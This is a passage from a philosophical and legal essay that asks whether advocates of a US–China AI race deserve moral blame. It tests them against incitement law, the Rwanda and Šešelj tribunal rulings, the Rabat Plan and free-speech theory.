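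Blaming people for every inaccurate forecast would therefore mean blaming Churchill along with the Admiralty of 1909. Judging them only by whether war came would excuse both, since Britain fought Germany five years after the naval scare. In the 1909 cabinet, he and David Lloyd George had themselves opposed the extra battleships. Churchill later wrote in *The World Crisis* that they had been "right in the narrow sense" but "absolutely wrong in relation to the deep tides of destiny". That does not amount to calling the whole alarm a fabrication, and it also shows how a later war can make a bad forecast look wise.

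What matters for blame is what the speaker had reason to believe. Applied in this way, the standard gives the following results.

| | Mulliner | Shearer | Churchill |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Facts mostly right, fears excessive | Not the main charge | Main warning right, some figures too high |
| Concealed sponsorship | No, the Admiralty knew his business | Yes | One private debt to a supporter |
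| Sabotage of negotiations | No | Tried to, for secret pay | Opposed disarmament openly |

Sir Henry Strakosch, a financier who had made his career in South African gold mining, supplied Churchill with figures on German arms spending. In March 1938 he also took over Churchill's heavy losses on the stock market, and neither man told the public. Churchill should have disclosed this. But he had been giving the same warnings for five years, and Strakosch did not make weapons, so there is no good reason to think the money changed what he said. Concealing such an arrangement is a reason to check a speaker's claims, but it does not show that they are false.

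Churchill and Mulliner fare much more alike on these tests than their reputations suggest. Churchill had no factory that needed orders and took more political risk, but both men relied on real evidence and expected somewhat too much from it. This result looks more reasonable if one accepts Seligmann's evidence that the real Mulliner was a minor informant with an obvious interest, though it looks like a failure if the standard is meant to punish the Mulliner of the campaigners' story. The standard separates both men from Shearer, and it would have condemned Mulliner if he had invented the machinery at Essen.

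The naval scare also suggests how to judge claims about China. The Admiralty knew for years that Krupp was expanding but did not conclude that Germany would break its published timetable. The navy minister, Reginald McKenna, told Parliament in March 1909 that the expansion had been well known in the winter of 1907–8 and was readily explained by Germany's new naval law (Hansard 1909). The early contracts changed his mind. Chinese models that nearly equal American ones are evidence of what China could do, as Krupp's new workshops at Essen were for Germany. An advocate who says that Beijing has a secret crash programme for superintelligence needs evidence like the early contracts, or else should say that he is guessing.

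Honest advocates can still make a race worse. Tirpitz ordered two ships early to save money and keep workers employed, and McKenna, who had come to the Admiralty determined to limit spending, sincerely believed that Germany was secretly gaining a lead. Each gave the other side a reason for suspicion. Under the standard for arms promoters, Tirpitz would be to blame for his secrecy and the Admiralty for discounting the commercial explanation for the early orders, but neither would be responsible for the whole naval race. A race advocate who checks his facts, discloses his interests and argues openly against a treaty would not be to blame, even if his speeches alarmed Beijing.

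## Incitement and how closely race advocacy meets its tests

The inquiries into arms promoters were mostly about honesty. Incitement is speech meant to move others to commit a wrong, so even a completely honest speaker can be guilty of it. It differs from instigation, persuasion and warning.

A man who tells an angry crowd outside a data centre to burn it down tonight has incited arson, even if everyone then goes home. If the crowd burns the building and his words contributed, he has also instigated the arson. If he instead writes an essay asking Congress to close the data centre, he is trying to persuade people to support a lawful measure. If he tells the neighbours that the batteries inside could catch fire, he is warning them. A warning can also be incitement, as when he tells an armed crowd that the guards are about to shoot.

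A typical race advocate might be an executive who writes newspaper articles and speaks at congressional hearings. He says that the United States must build advanced AI before China does, that losing would leave the world under authoritarian control, and that the government should supply more electricity, block chip exports and keep safety rules light. He appears to be persuading and warning. To call him an inciter, a critic would have to identify a wrong that he wants his listeners to commit.

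### Why incitement needs no result

Appeal judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, a UN court, distinguished incitement from instigation in 2007. *Direct and public incitement to commit genocide*, published by the tribunal's successor, the IRMCT, reproduces the passage. Instigation is a way of sharing responsibility for someone else's crime, so a prosecutor must prove that the prompting substantially contributed to that crime. Incitement to genocide is a crime in its own right, and a speaker commits it "as soon as the discourse in question is uttered or published", whatever the listeners do next. Lawyers call such crimes, which include attempt and conspiracy, inchoate.

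The main reason for this rule is prevention. When states were drafting the Genocide Convention in October 1948, the United States proposed removing incitement from the list of punishable acts. The proposal lost by 27 votes to 16, with 5 abstentions. Many delegations that voted against it said a treaty meant to prevent genocide had to cover incitement even when nobody acted on it.

There is also a fairness argument for punishing incitement that fails. If two men give the same speech to similar crowds, and one crowd kills someone while the other goes home because it starts to rain, the speakers made the same choice and differ only in luck. Many people still feel that the man whose crowd killed someone is more to blame, and some legal systems punish failed attempts less severely. Simon Bikindi, a popular singer who had called for the killing of Tutsi through a loudspeaker on a vehicle, argued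 on appeal at the Rwanda tribunal that incitement was less grave than genocide because it needs no result. The judges rejected this in 2010, according to the IRMCT, and said that incitement deserves serious punishment even if no killing follows.

This rule helps critics of race advocacy in one respect, because a charge of incitement would not require evidence that the speeches made China more suspicious. There is little evidence that the speeches, rather than chip controls and other measures, have done so. But the case would then rest entirely on what the speaker said and meant. A critic who says that race advocates have already made the world more dangerous is accusing them of something closer to instigation, and has to show that their words contributed.

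International criminal law punishes incitement that no one acts on only when the crime incited is genocide. The statute of the International Criminal Court contains no such offence for aggression. Many national legal systems punish incitement to ordinary crimes such as arson and murder.

### Dennis and the weighing of unlikely disasters

American judges first developed their incitement tests in cases against people who opposed a war, as Justice William Douglas recounted in his separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). In 1919 the Court upheld convictions for pamphlets against conscription and for a speech by the socialist leader Eugene Debs, on the ground that such words could obstruct recruitment. The test was whether the words created a "clear and present danger" of a harm that Congress could prevent. Governments have thus used incitement law to protect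 a war from its critics, which is a caution for anyone who hopes to use it against warmongers.

In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court loosened the test. It upheld the convictions of eleven leaders of the American Communist Party for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government, although they had not attempted a revolution. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four of the justices, adopted a formula from the appeals judge Learned Hand, under which a court asks whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction of speech needed to avoid the danger. Vinson said the government did not have to wait "until the putsch is about to be executed". He also rejected probability of success as the criterion, because even a hopeless rebellion does damage.

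Hand had used a similar formula in 1947 to define negligence. A barge owner is negligent if he fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. The formula works fairly well for barges because they have broken loose often enough for people to estimate the risk. It works much less well for a speech that might contribute to the end of the world, since there is no similar record from which to estimate the probability.

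Suppose the executive's speech raises the chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion people by one in ten million. (All the numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the effect of one speech on such a risk.) The expected death toll is the number of possible deaths multiplied by the added probability:

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800

A man who urges a mob to kill a prisoner, with an even chance that it obeys, causes half a death in expectation. On these figures, the executive's testimony is 1,600 times worse. Even if the testimony added only a one-in-eight-billion chance that everyone dies, its expected toll would be one death, twice that of the man's incitement.

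Opponents of the race are also to blame by the same arithmetic. A campaigner for a pause in AI development might persuade only the careful developers to stop. If that raises the chance that a reckless developer builds a lethal system first by one in ten million, it adds another 800 expected deaths.

The campaigner can fairly reply that only the net effect matters, and that a pause would reduce other risks by more, but the executive can also appeal to the net effect. Suppose his speech adds three chances in ten million of losing control of AI and removes four chances in ten million of an equally deadly disaster under a Chinese victory. He has then saved 800 lives on balance. If it removes only two, he has caused 800 deaths on balance. The verdict depends on the difference between two guesses, and each side will choose guesses that favor it.

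In addition to applying the formula, Vinson held that the law required proof that the defendants intended to overthrow the government by force, and he gave great weight to the party's discipline and its readiness to act on its leaders' orders. An executive who fears a catastrophe has no comparable intention. A critic who applies the formula without requiring intent could blame nearly everyone who discusses extreme risks. The formula may still be a sensible guide for a regulator deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster, since that decision does not blame anyone.

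### Brandenburg, Hess and imminence

In the 1960s, Clarence Brandenburg, a leader of the Ku Klux Klan in Ohio, invited a Cincinnati television reporter to a rally on a farm. Film of the rally showed twelve hooded figures, some armed, burning a cross. Brandenburg said that if the government went on suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform.

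The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 1969. It held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speaker directs it to "inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and it is likely to have that effect. A prosecutor therefore has to prove that the speaker intended to cause unlawful action and that the action was both likely and imminent. The justices distinguished teaching in the abstract that violence is justified from preparing a group to commit it. They did not overrule *Dennis*, and claimed that it had already followed this principle. Douglas wrote more frankly that *Dennis* had distorted the older test "beyond recognition", and that the threats in such cases had been "often loud but always puny".

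Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the word "imminent" strictly in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). In May 1970, 100 to 150 protesters against the Vietnam War had blocked a street at Indiana University. As the sheriff's men cleared it, a demonstrator named Gregory Hess said loudly, with an expletive, that they would take the street later, or perhaps again. The sheriff arrested him for disorderly conduct. The Court reversed the conviction because his words were at worst "advocacy of illegal action at some indefinite future time" and were not addressed to any particular person or group. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the majority had made too much of the word "later". He argued that a loud promise to retake a street, made while facing a crowd that had just been driven off it, could well have been a call to act at once.

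The typical race advocate is much further from incitement than Hess was. Building data centres and restricting chip exports are lawful, so advocating them isn't incitement under the American test, whatever the timing. The advocate doesn't call for the war that the race could lead to, which a critic might say is the unlawful action, and nobody can say when that war would come, if at all. Even Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb rogue data centres, which does call for force, would be protected under *Hess*, because it concerns what governments should do under an agreement that does not yet exist.

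Some race advocates say that the country has two or three years to secure its lead. This deadline doesn't make the harm imminent in the legal sense, because imminence concerns how soon listeners will do something unlawful. The deadline may pressure officials to skip safety checks, but a court would treat that as bad policy unless a law required the checks.

Judges require imminence partly because the state has no need to silence a speech that others still have time to answer, and the same is true of war propaganda. Whether imminence should also be required before merely blaming a speaker is a separate question.

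The American tests give great weight to the speaker's purpose. In a 1925 dissent that Douglas quoted, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "Every idea is an incitement" and that an opinion differs from an incitement in the narrower sense only in "the speaker's enthusiasm for the result". That goes too far, since a call to burn a building tonight also differs in content from an essay on property. But his remark suggests a useful way to compare race advocates. An advocate who is enthusiastic about American leadership and merely accepts the risk of war differs from one who would welcome a war.

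### Directness in the Rwanda media case

Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, between April and July 1994. The tribunal tried three men for their roles in media that had encouraged the killing. Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza had helped found RTLM, a popular radio station, and Hassan Ngeze edited the newspaper *Kangura*. In 2003 the trial judges convicted all three of genocide and of inciting it, among other crimes.

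The appeal judges were stricter. Their summary, ICTR's *Nahimana et al. v. The Prosecutor* (2007), separates what the media said before and after April 6, 1994, when unknown attackers shot down the president's plane and the massacres began. The judges made the following findings on the broadcasts and articles of 1994.

| Material | Direct incitement to genocide | Significant contribution to the killings |
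|---|---|---|
| RTLM before April 6 | Not proved | Not proved |
| RTLM after April 6 | Proved for some broadcasts | Proved |
| *Kangura* | Proved for some articles | Not proved |

The judges upheld Ngeze's conviction for incitement although they could not find that his newspaper had contributed significantly to the genocide. If the law had punished only instigation, which requires such a contribution, his articles would have gone unpunished. The judges cleared Nahimana of instigating genocide because no evidence showed that he had played an active part in the broadcasts after April 6. They still held him responsible as a superior, because he could have stopped or punished the staff who were inciting murder and did neither.

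A speech counts as direct incitement only if it calls for genocide, and a "vague or indirect suggestion" is not enough, according to the judgment that IRMCT reproduces. Hate speech that makes listeners more receptive to genocide is not enough either. The Soviet Union twice proposed that the Genocide Convention also cover hate propaganda, but the other delegates refused. But the call need not be explicit. The judges considered what the words meant in Kinyarwanda, the national language, and how the intended audience understood them. If a speech is still ambiguous in context, the court must acquit.

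A defender of race advocacy can rely on this rule, since "win the AI race" is not a call for an attack in any ordinary context. American officials take the phrase to mean more chips and less regulation. It would be a call for an attack if the speaker and his audience both knew that "winning" meant a planned strike.

A deeper problem is that an inciter does harm through people who follow him, while much of the harm in a security dilemma comes from people who hear the speech as a threat. A Chinese official who reads the executive's testimony and asks for a larger budget is not obeying it. His alarm may be foreseeable, and a decent speaker should consider it, but the Rwanda judges would not have treated his reading as the meaning of the speech, because the executive was not addressing him. In ordinary language the accusation is closer to provocation than to incitement. Only the first step in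 the critics' account, in which the advocate persuades his own government to drop safety rules, has the structure of incitement, and dropping such rules is usually lawful.

### Contribution in the Šešelj appeal

Vojislav Šešelj, a Serbian nationalist politician, made inflammatory speeches during the wars in Yugoslavia. A tribunal acquitted him in 2016, and appeal judges partly reversed the acquittal in April 2018. Because they applied the law of instigation, the appeal judges had to decide whether his speeches had contributed to crimes.

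The prosecution failed on most of Šešelj's speeches, even where he had threatened "rivers of blood". *The Šešelj Appeal Judgement*, by Karnavas, quotes the judges' reasoning that a court could reasonably find the link between a speech and a crime tenuous if a long time had passed between them, because other factors may have influenced the people who committed the crime. The judges also called the evidence of the speeches' specific effect "highly circumstantial", according to the SENSE Center, which documents the Yugoslav war crimes trials.

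Šešelj's speech at Hrtkovci, a village in Serbia with many Croat residents, was different. On May 6, 1992, he called for the expulsion of the non-Serbian population. The judges found that the speech had substantially contributed to his followers' subsequent actions and convicted him of instigating deportation and persecution, among other crimes, according to IRMCT's *Appeals Chamber Reverses Šešelj’s Acquittal, in part, and Convicts him of Crimes*. He had told a particular audience what to do to particular people, and the expulsions followed soon afterwards in the same village.

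The typical race advocate's words are more like the speeches that failed the tests for incitement. If Washington weakens a safety rule two years after an advocate testifies, the lobbying of several companies, an election and the views of the president's advisers may all have mattered more than the testimony. The case would be stronger against an adviser whose memo a minister acted on the following week. Even after proving that the adviser contributed to the decision, a critic would still have to show that the decision was a crime or some other wrong.

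### The six factors of the Rabat Plan

The UN's human rights office, OHCHR, held expert workshops in 2011 on how states should apply Article 20(2), the Covenant's clause on hatred. The workshops led to OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action*, which experts adopted on October 5, 2012. It contains a six-part test for deciding when speech is serious enough to be a crime. The test covers hatred against national, racial or religious groups, as UNHCR's *Special considerations for hate speech* also makes clear, so it applies to advocacy of an AI race only by analogy.

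| Factor | What a court considers | Typical race advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Social and political conditions at the time | Serious tension between two nuclear powers, but no war |
| Speaker | Position and standing with the audience | Often high |
| Intent | Whether he means to move the audience against the group | Wants his country to lead, and usually to avoid war |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative the words are | Urgent and sometimes warlike, but the requests are for chips, power and money |
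| Extent | Size of the audience, medium and repetition | National press, public hearings and social media |
| Likelihood, including imminence | Whether the speech would probably lead to action soon | Any violence is distant and depends on several governments |

The executive scores fairly high on speaker and extent, and the context is at least worrying. But a statement must meet all six parts of the test to amount to a criminal offence (OHCHR 2022), which UN guidance quoted by the Carter Center calls "a high threshold". He clearly does not meet the parts on intent, content and likelihood.

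The executive's failure to meet the intent requirement matters most to a critic. Media Defence's *Hate Speech* points out that the Rabat Plan requires "advocacy" and "incitement", and that merely circulating the material is not enough. Negligence and recklessness are not enough either, yet the more careful critics of race advocacy allege recklessness. They say the executive knows about the dangers of war and uncontrolled AI and adds to them anyway, but they seldom say he wants either outcome. Even if their complaint is true, it fails the Rabat test.

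The factors are still useful as a list of things to find out. Someone judging the executive would want to know how many people listen to him, whether he repeats claims after others correct them, and how tense relations were when he spoke. By treating these facts as matters of degree, they can distinguish a cabinet secretary speaking during a crisis over Taiwan from a blogger writing in a quiet month.

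### Benesch's dangerous speech framework

Susan Benesch, an American human rights lawyer, developed a standard that does not require intent. She defines dangerous speech as any form of expression that can increase the risk that its audience will condone or take part in violence against members of another group. A person can therefore spread it without realising. To judge the risk, she considers the message, the audience, the speaker, the medium, and the historical and social context. Not all five have to add to the risk, so even an obscure speaker can be dangerous if the audience is frightened enough.

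Before mass violence, speakers have repeatedly compared the other group to vermin or disease, or claimed that it threatens the survival or purity of their own. They have also used the "accusation in a mirror", claiming that the other group is about to do to them what their own side is preparing to do to it, so that an attack seems like self-defence.

Parts of race advocacy resemble this last pattern. An executive who says that China will dominate the world with AI unless America does so first accuses China of seeking the dominance he recommends for America. Some people who believed this might accept a preventive strike that they would otherwise have rejected. But the same words can also be a true warning. Members of Congress who hear them at a budget hearing are less likely than a militia to respond with violence, though a few may one day vote on the use of force. Most race advocacy probably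 does little to make violence more acceptable, but no one has measured this effect directly.

Benesch meant her framework for recognising and countering dangerous speech, mainly without censorship. Speech can be dangerous by her definition even when the speaker is innocent, so the framework suits criticism better than blame. But an executive who has heard a serious explanation of how his words might prepare people for a war can no longer say that the possibility never occurred to him. Benesch has not offered the framework as a definition of war propaganda. Aswad cites a 2022 talk in which Benesch said that Article 20(1) had received "very, very little explication" and urgently needed more attention from scholars.

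### Hostile speech about Chinese people

Some speech about the AI race is hostile to Chinese people as well as to the Chinese state. It deserves separate treatment because the victims, the harm and the rule are different. Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred "that constitutes incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". The speaker must promote hatred of a group, not just of a government or ruling party, and must also incite the audience to act on that hatred or share the hostility.

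An executive who says that the Chinese government steals American technology is accusing a state, while one who says that engineers born in China are its spies is accusing people because of where they come from. Speakers often move from the first accusation to the second, sometimes within a single sentence about "the Chinese". In December 2020 Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote on Twitter that China had a 5,000-year history of cheating and stealing. She was not discussing AI in particular, but her charge can hardly have been about the Communist Party alone, because the Party was founded in 1921. In 2019 Kiron Skinner, the State Department's director of policy planning, described China as the first great-power competitor of the United States that was "not Caucasian".

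Kerry McInerney, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, connects language of this kind to AI in her 2024 article "Yellow Techno-Peril". She argues that the story of a US–China AI arms race draws on the idea of a clash of civilisations and on the much older fear of a "Yellow Peril", which pictured East Asians as a mass threatening the West. Her argument explains why some advocates of an AI race describe Chinese technology as alien or sinister when they would call the same product innovative if it came from California. But it is an interpretation of language, and does not establish how common such themes are in race advocacy or whether they make readers treat anyone worse. A speaker can also want America to lead for reasons unrelated to ancestry, such as China's censorship and its treatment of the Uyghurs.

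Other evidence shows that rivalry between the two states has harmed people of Chinese origin, though none of it isolates the effect of speech about AI. The Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, led to several failed prosecutions of scientists. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for "Caught in the Crossfire" (2023), and 72 percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. Prosecutions and visa rules probably explain more of that fear than speeches do.

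More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields, though President Trump said that August that he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In a 2025 survey for The Asian American Foundation, about 40 percent of Americans agreed that Asian Americans are more loyal to their countries of origin than to the United States, roughly twice the share in 2021. The closest evidence about wording is a 2021 study of pandemic tweets by Yulin Hswen and colleagues. About half of the hashtags in tweets tagged "#chinesevirus" were hostile to Asians, compared with about a fifth in tweets tagged "#covid19". People who already disliked Asians may have preferred the first tag, so the study does not prove that the phrase created the hostility.

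Article 20(2), the rule on hatred, fits the worst of this speech better than Article 20(1) fits advocacy of an AI race. It does not require a war, and it covers discrimination as well as violence. Listeners can also do the harm themselves, as incitement requires, and the harm can be imminent. A manager who hears that Chinese-born engineers are spies can reject a job application the next morning, without waiting for a government decision.

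In 2004, a UN committee on racial discrimination recommended that states counter any tendency to "target, stigmatize, stereotype or profile" non-citizens by race or national origin, "especially by politicians, officials, educators and the media". The recommendation, included in *Hate Speech and Limits on Propaganda*, a collection of UN comments, covers much more than incitement to hatred, including milder speech, and states need not use criminal law to follow it. The collection also includes the Human Rights Committee's view that even a declared emergency does not excuse a government that engages in war propaganda or incites national hatred. A government that considered the AI race an emergency would therefore have no exemption under the Covenant.

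As with war propaganda, neither the United States nor China has a duty under the Covenant to enforce this clause. *Brandenburg* would usually also protect an American who said these things. The moral objection to saying them does not depend on the Covenant or on *Brandenburg*.

The typical executive described above breaks none of these rules. He criticises a government and asks for limits on chips, and he may truthfully say that China spies on American laboratories. In March 2024, for example, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing the company's AI trade secrets. A laboratory can respond to such a case by limiting and logging access for everyone who handles sensitive files. But if the executive uses the case to urge other companies not to hire Chinese engineers, he is asking them to discriminate against people who have done nothing wrong, and the seriousness of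 the charge against Ding does not excuse that.

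## Which legal requirements carry over to moral blame

The typical race advocate breaks none of the rules in these three bodies of law. His defenders conclude that the law offers no reason to blame him. His critics reply that the reasons behind the rules apply to him even where the rules do not. Both arguments fail, each at a particular step.

### The argument from misfit

The defenders argue as follows.

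1. The legal standards cover only speech that promotes aggression or another serious crime, that the speaker makes with intent or knowledge, and that comes close to the harm.
2. Race advocacy usually lacks these features.
3. The legal standards therefore do not cover race advocacy.
4. If the legal standards do not cover some speech, they give no ground for blaming it.
5. The legal standards therefore give no ground for blaming race advocates.

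The first step simplifies the law a little, since the Tokyo judges counted speeches that Hashimoto made years before a war. But it is close enough, and the second step is true of most advocates. The fourth step is weak because it would hold only if every legal requirement measured how far the speaker was at fault, and many legal rules have other purposes. For example, a limitation period may prevent a hit-and-run driver from being tried after some years, even though he is still at fault.

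The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981) that if a person has a right to do something, others must not interfere, even if doing it is wrong. His examples include a lottery winner who gives nothing to charity, a man who is rude to strangers in a railway carriage, and a campaign worker who manipulates simple-minded voters. The last example is uncomfortably close to some lobbying about China. In each case, others can tell the person that he is behaving badly, but they may not force him to stop. Waldron thought rights have to work this way because, if they protected only choices with nothing wrong in them, they would cover little beyond matters of taste.

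Philosophers have disputed the right to do wrong ever since, though mostly in ways that do not help the race advocate. Ori Herstein's *Defending the Right to Do Wrong* describes it as a right against the enforcement of a duty and bases it on the value of an autonomous life. The right therefore presupposes that the speaker has a duty. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger objects in *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) that people can live autonomously by choosing among permissible acts, since some of those are morally better than others. She thinks the intuition behind Waldron's examples comes from a principle of caution about interfering. If she is right, a lobbyist has no right to lie about China and can ask only that officials be cautious about stopping him.

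In *Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of Pomona College course notes, a student objects that Waldron has shown only a right against some kinds of interference. The argument here needs only that limited right. A race advocate has a strong claim not to be imprisoned for a speech, but that does not give him a claim against others calling it reckless.

Waldron's point implies that legal protection doesn't excuse race advocacy, but it gives no reason to blame the advocates. Much legally protected speech is also morally acceptable, so a critic still has to show that race advocacy is wrong.

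### Separating fault from restraint of the state

The legal requirements can help a critic judge blame once he sets aside those that exist only to restrain the state. In a review of the debate over hate speech, Jeffrey Howard (2019), a political philosopher at University College London, first asks whether the right to free speech covers such speech, then whether speakers have a moral duty to refrain from it, and finally whether anyone should enforce that duty. Enforcement depends on practical matters. Officials make mistakes, governments abuse their powers, and answering a speaker may work better than coercing him. *Setting Fire to Reason* (Howard 2026) again treats the moral limits of speech separately from their translation into law, with incitement as its main example.

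We can sort the requirements by imagining a court that never makes a mistake, that no government can misuse, and that frightens only the guilty. A requirement that this court would keep has something to do with fault. One that it could drop exists because real courts fall short of this standard. In *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026) considers a similar case about deliberate political lies. Someone asked him whether he would still oppose a ban on disinformation if people could reliably detect bad faith, and he concedes that perhaps he would not. He opposes a ban in practice because insincerity in politics is hard to detect and the bodies that would have to detect it often have interests of their own, but neither reason suggests that the liar is innocent.

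| Requirement | What it does in law | Bearing on culpability |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Confines the offence to speech for aggression or another serious crime | Strong, but a grave danger can take the place of a crime |
| Intent | Picks out speakers who want the wrong, and leaves a margin of safety for others | Affects the degree, since reckless people are also at fault |
| Knowledge | Excuses people who did not know what they were contributing to | Strong, and includes what they should have known |
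| Authority | Limits the crime of aggression to leaders | Partial, since power and access to facts increase the duty of care |
| Likelihood | Keeps the state from punishing harmless talk | Strong, judged by what the speaker could tell at the time |
| Imminence | Leaves time to answer the speaker before the state steps in | Weak, except as evidence of likelihood |
| Precision | Warns citizens and restrains officials | None for the speaker, though the accuser must be specific |

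A perfect court could drop the imminence requirement more easily than any other. An engineer who certifies a dam he knows will collapse is as guilty if it collapses in twenty years as in twenty days. Delay matters indirectly, because it usually makes the harm less certain and gives other people a chance to prevent it. A speaker may reasonably expect someone to correct him. But some race advocates weaken this excuse when they tell Congress it has no time to debate safety rules, because they can hardly argue later that it had plenty of time to debate their claims.

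Intent is harder to classify because requiring it both protects lawful speech and measures fault. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about a man who had sent hundreds of unwanted messages to a singer, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state must prove at least recklessness before it punishes someone for a threat. The majority wanted to keep people from suppressing lawful speech out of fear that a court might misread it; it did not think that careless threats deserve protection for their own sake. It added that incitement requires a stronger form of intent because it is so close to political advocacy. Part of the intent requirement is therefore a margin of safety for innocent speakers, and a critic who has no power to punish needs a smaller margin. The rest measures fault, since someone who wants a disaster is worse than someone who accepts the risk of one, though the second person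 isn't blameless.

A critic does not have to meet the criminal standard of proof. Schacht was acquitted because the prosecution could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that he knew of the Nazis' plans for aggressive war. A historian may conclude on weaker evidence that he probably knew, as long as she makes the uncertainty clear. Knowledge still matters to moral blame, because a speaker who could not have discovered a danger has a good excuse for ignoring it.

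The requirement that a speaker hold authority does not carry over to moral blame. A columnist who knows as much as a minister is not excused by his lack of authority, though his words usually have less effect. The requirement that an offense be precisely defined carries over only in part. In law, it protects people from officials who would stretch a vague statute. People don't need a statute to know that lying about a rival's weapons is wrong, but someone accused of wrongdoing can still fairly ask what they are accused of.

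The advocates' defenders still have a good, though smaller, argument. The lack of an aggressive war matters to moral blame too, so a critic has to identify some other wrong and cannot simply treat support for data centres as a mild form of support for invasion.

### Whether listeners' choices relieve the speaker

Almost every accusation against race advocates faces a further difficulty, because other people make the decisions the advocates argue for. When an executive argues against safety rules, for example, it is members of Congress who repeal them, after considering what he and others have told them.

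The philosopher T. M. Scanlon made the best-known argument for protecting speakers when listeners choose to act on what they hear, in "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972). He proposed a "Millian principle", named after John Stuart Mill, under which two kinds of harm can never help justify a legal restriction on speech. One is the harm people suffer when speech gives them false beliefs. The other is harm from what listeners then do, if the only connection is that the speech led them to believe the act "worth performing".

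Scanlon derived the principle from the idea that a state may have only the powers its citizens could accept while regarding themselves as autonomous. An autonomous person decides for herself what to believe and how to weigh reasons, even though she knows she will sometimes be wrong. She could not consistently let the state keep an argument from her on the ground that it might convince her. Scanlon also thought that when a listener acts after judging the reasons for himself, his own judgement supersedes the speaker's contribution to the act.

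Suppose that an executive's testimony persuades Congress to repeal a testing requirement, and a dangerous AI model then escapes its developers' control. On Scanlon's theory, the government could not cite the accident as a reason for banning such testimony. That seems right, but the principle limits only legal restrictions, so it doesn't settle whether the executive behaved badly. It is doubtful that Congress's own judgement relieves the executive of responsibility. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare asks whether someone who advises a crime is really less responsible than the driver of the getaway car. The driver also helps a person who has made up his own mind, and few people would excuse him for that reason.

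Scanlon gave up most of the theory within a decade. In a 1978 article he pointed out that it was hard to reconcile with laws against deceptive advertising, whose purpose is to prevent false beliefs. It was also too lenient about libel. Even in 1972 he had to word the theory carefully so that a state could ban recipes for home-made nerve gas. He did this by distinguishing a speaker who supplies the means of harm from one who supplies reasons for it.

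Deceptive advertising is the most useful of these cases for judging race advocates. A buyer who chooses a car because the dealer lied about its brakes has made a choice, but the dealer controlled the evidence behind it. Likewise, an executive who invents a secret Chinese programme cannot excuse himself by saying that senators were free to weigh his claims. Simpson (2013), in *Intellectual Agency and Responsibility for Belief in Free Speech Theory*, notes that the law assigns responsibility for some speech harms on the assumption that people govern their own beliefs, and asks how their limited ability to do so affects that practice. Legislators at a hearing on AI face these limits because they depend on companies for most of what they know about unreleased models.

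Howard (2019), in *Dangerous Speech*, argues that people have a duty not to endanger one another, including through a third person's free decision. On his view, the speaker can deserve blame without reducing the listener's full responsibility for what he does. The British Academy essay that previews the argument, *Should we ban dangerous speech?*, starts from what people owe one another before considering what free speech protects.

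On the narrower question of blame, Howard's view is more convincing, and it is compatible with much of Scanlon's view of what governments may do. But Howard's essay defines dangerous speech as speech that risks inspiring criminal violence, and members of Congress who repeal a testing requirement commit no crime. To apply Howard's duty to race advocates, a critic has to show that lawful decisions can also wrong the people they endanger.

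Some of the feared harm comes from how the rival's officials react, though the speaker never meant to persuade them. Blaming him for every foreseeable reaction would give the rival a veto over what people say. A reaction he foresaw counts towards blame only if he had no good reason to say what he did.

### The argument from analogy

The critics' argument also has a simple form.

1. War propaganda is wrong because the speaker knowingly or recklessly raises the risk that others will do grave harm.
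2. Race advocates knowingly or recklessly raise the risk that others will do grave harm.
3. Speech that shares the feature that makes war propaganda wrong is wrong in the same way.
4. Race advocacy is therefore wrong in the same way.

The second step is false as a claim about all race advocates. Some have never heard a serious argument that racing is dangerous, and others have too small an audience to affect any risk. A critic can avoid this problem by accusing one speaker at a time. Three objections to the rest of the argument each have some force.

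A defender can argue that a war propagandist asks listeners to support aggression, which is wrong whether or not it succeeds, while an advocate of an AI race asks them to build AI, which is permissible and may cure diseases. The best reply is that a permissible activity can become wrong because of how people carry it out. Driving is permissible, but a passenger who goads two drivers into racing through a crowded town does wrong even if everyone gets home safely. Developing AI while skipping tests that might reveal a lethal fault would also endanger people who never agreed to the risk, many of them in countries with no say in the matter. This reply works against an advocate who wants to drop safety checks or rush so much that nobody can do them, but not against one who wants more power stations and better universities. The critic therefore has to identify the dangerous part of what the speaker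 asked for.

Defenders also point out that the propagandist wants the war, while the race advocate usually hopes there will be no catastrophe. Critics can reply that a propagandist may also prefer to get his way without war. Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, remarked that an aggressor is always peace-loving, since he would prefer to take over his neighbour's country unopposed, and Hashimoto wanted armaments partly so that Japan could get its way by threats. But the aggressor's plan requires other people to submit or die, whereas the race advocate's plan would succeed completely if no one came to harm. Recklessness is a fault, and a very serious one if the danger is large enough, but it is normally a lesser fault than wanting the harm. The critics should therefore drop the words "in the same way" from their conclusion.

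The strongest defence is that racing may be justified. Transformer reports that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI is that China wins global dominance and the West does not. If he is right, urging one's country to hurry resembles advocating self-defence, which the UN Human Rights Committee does not count as war propaganda.

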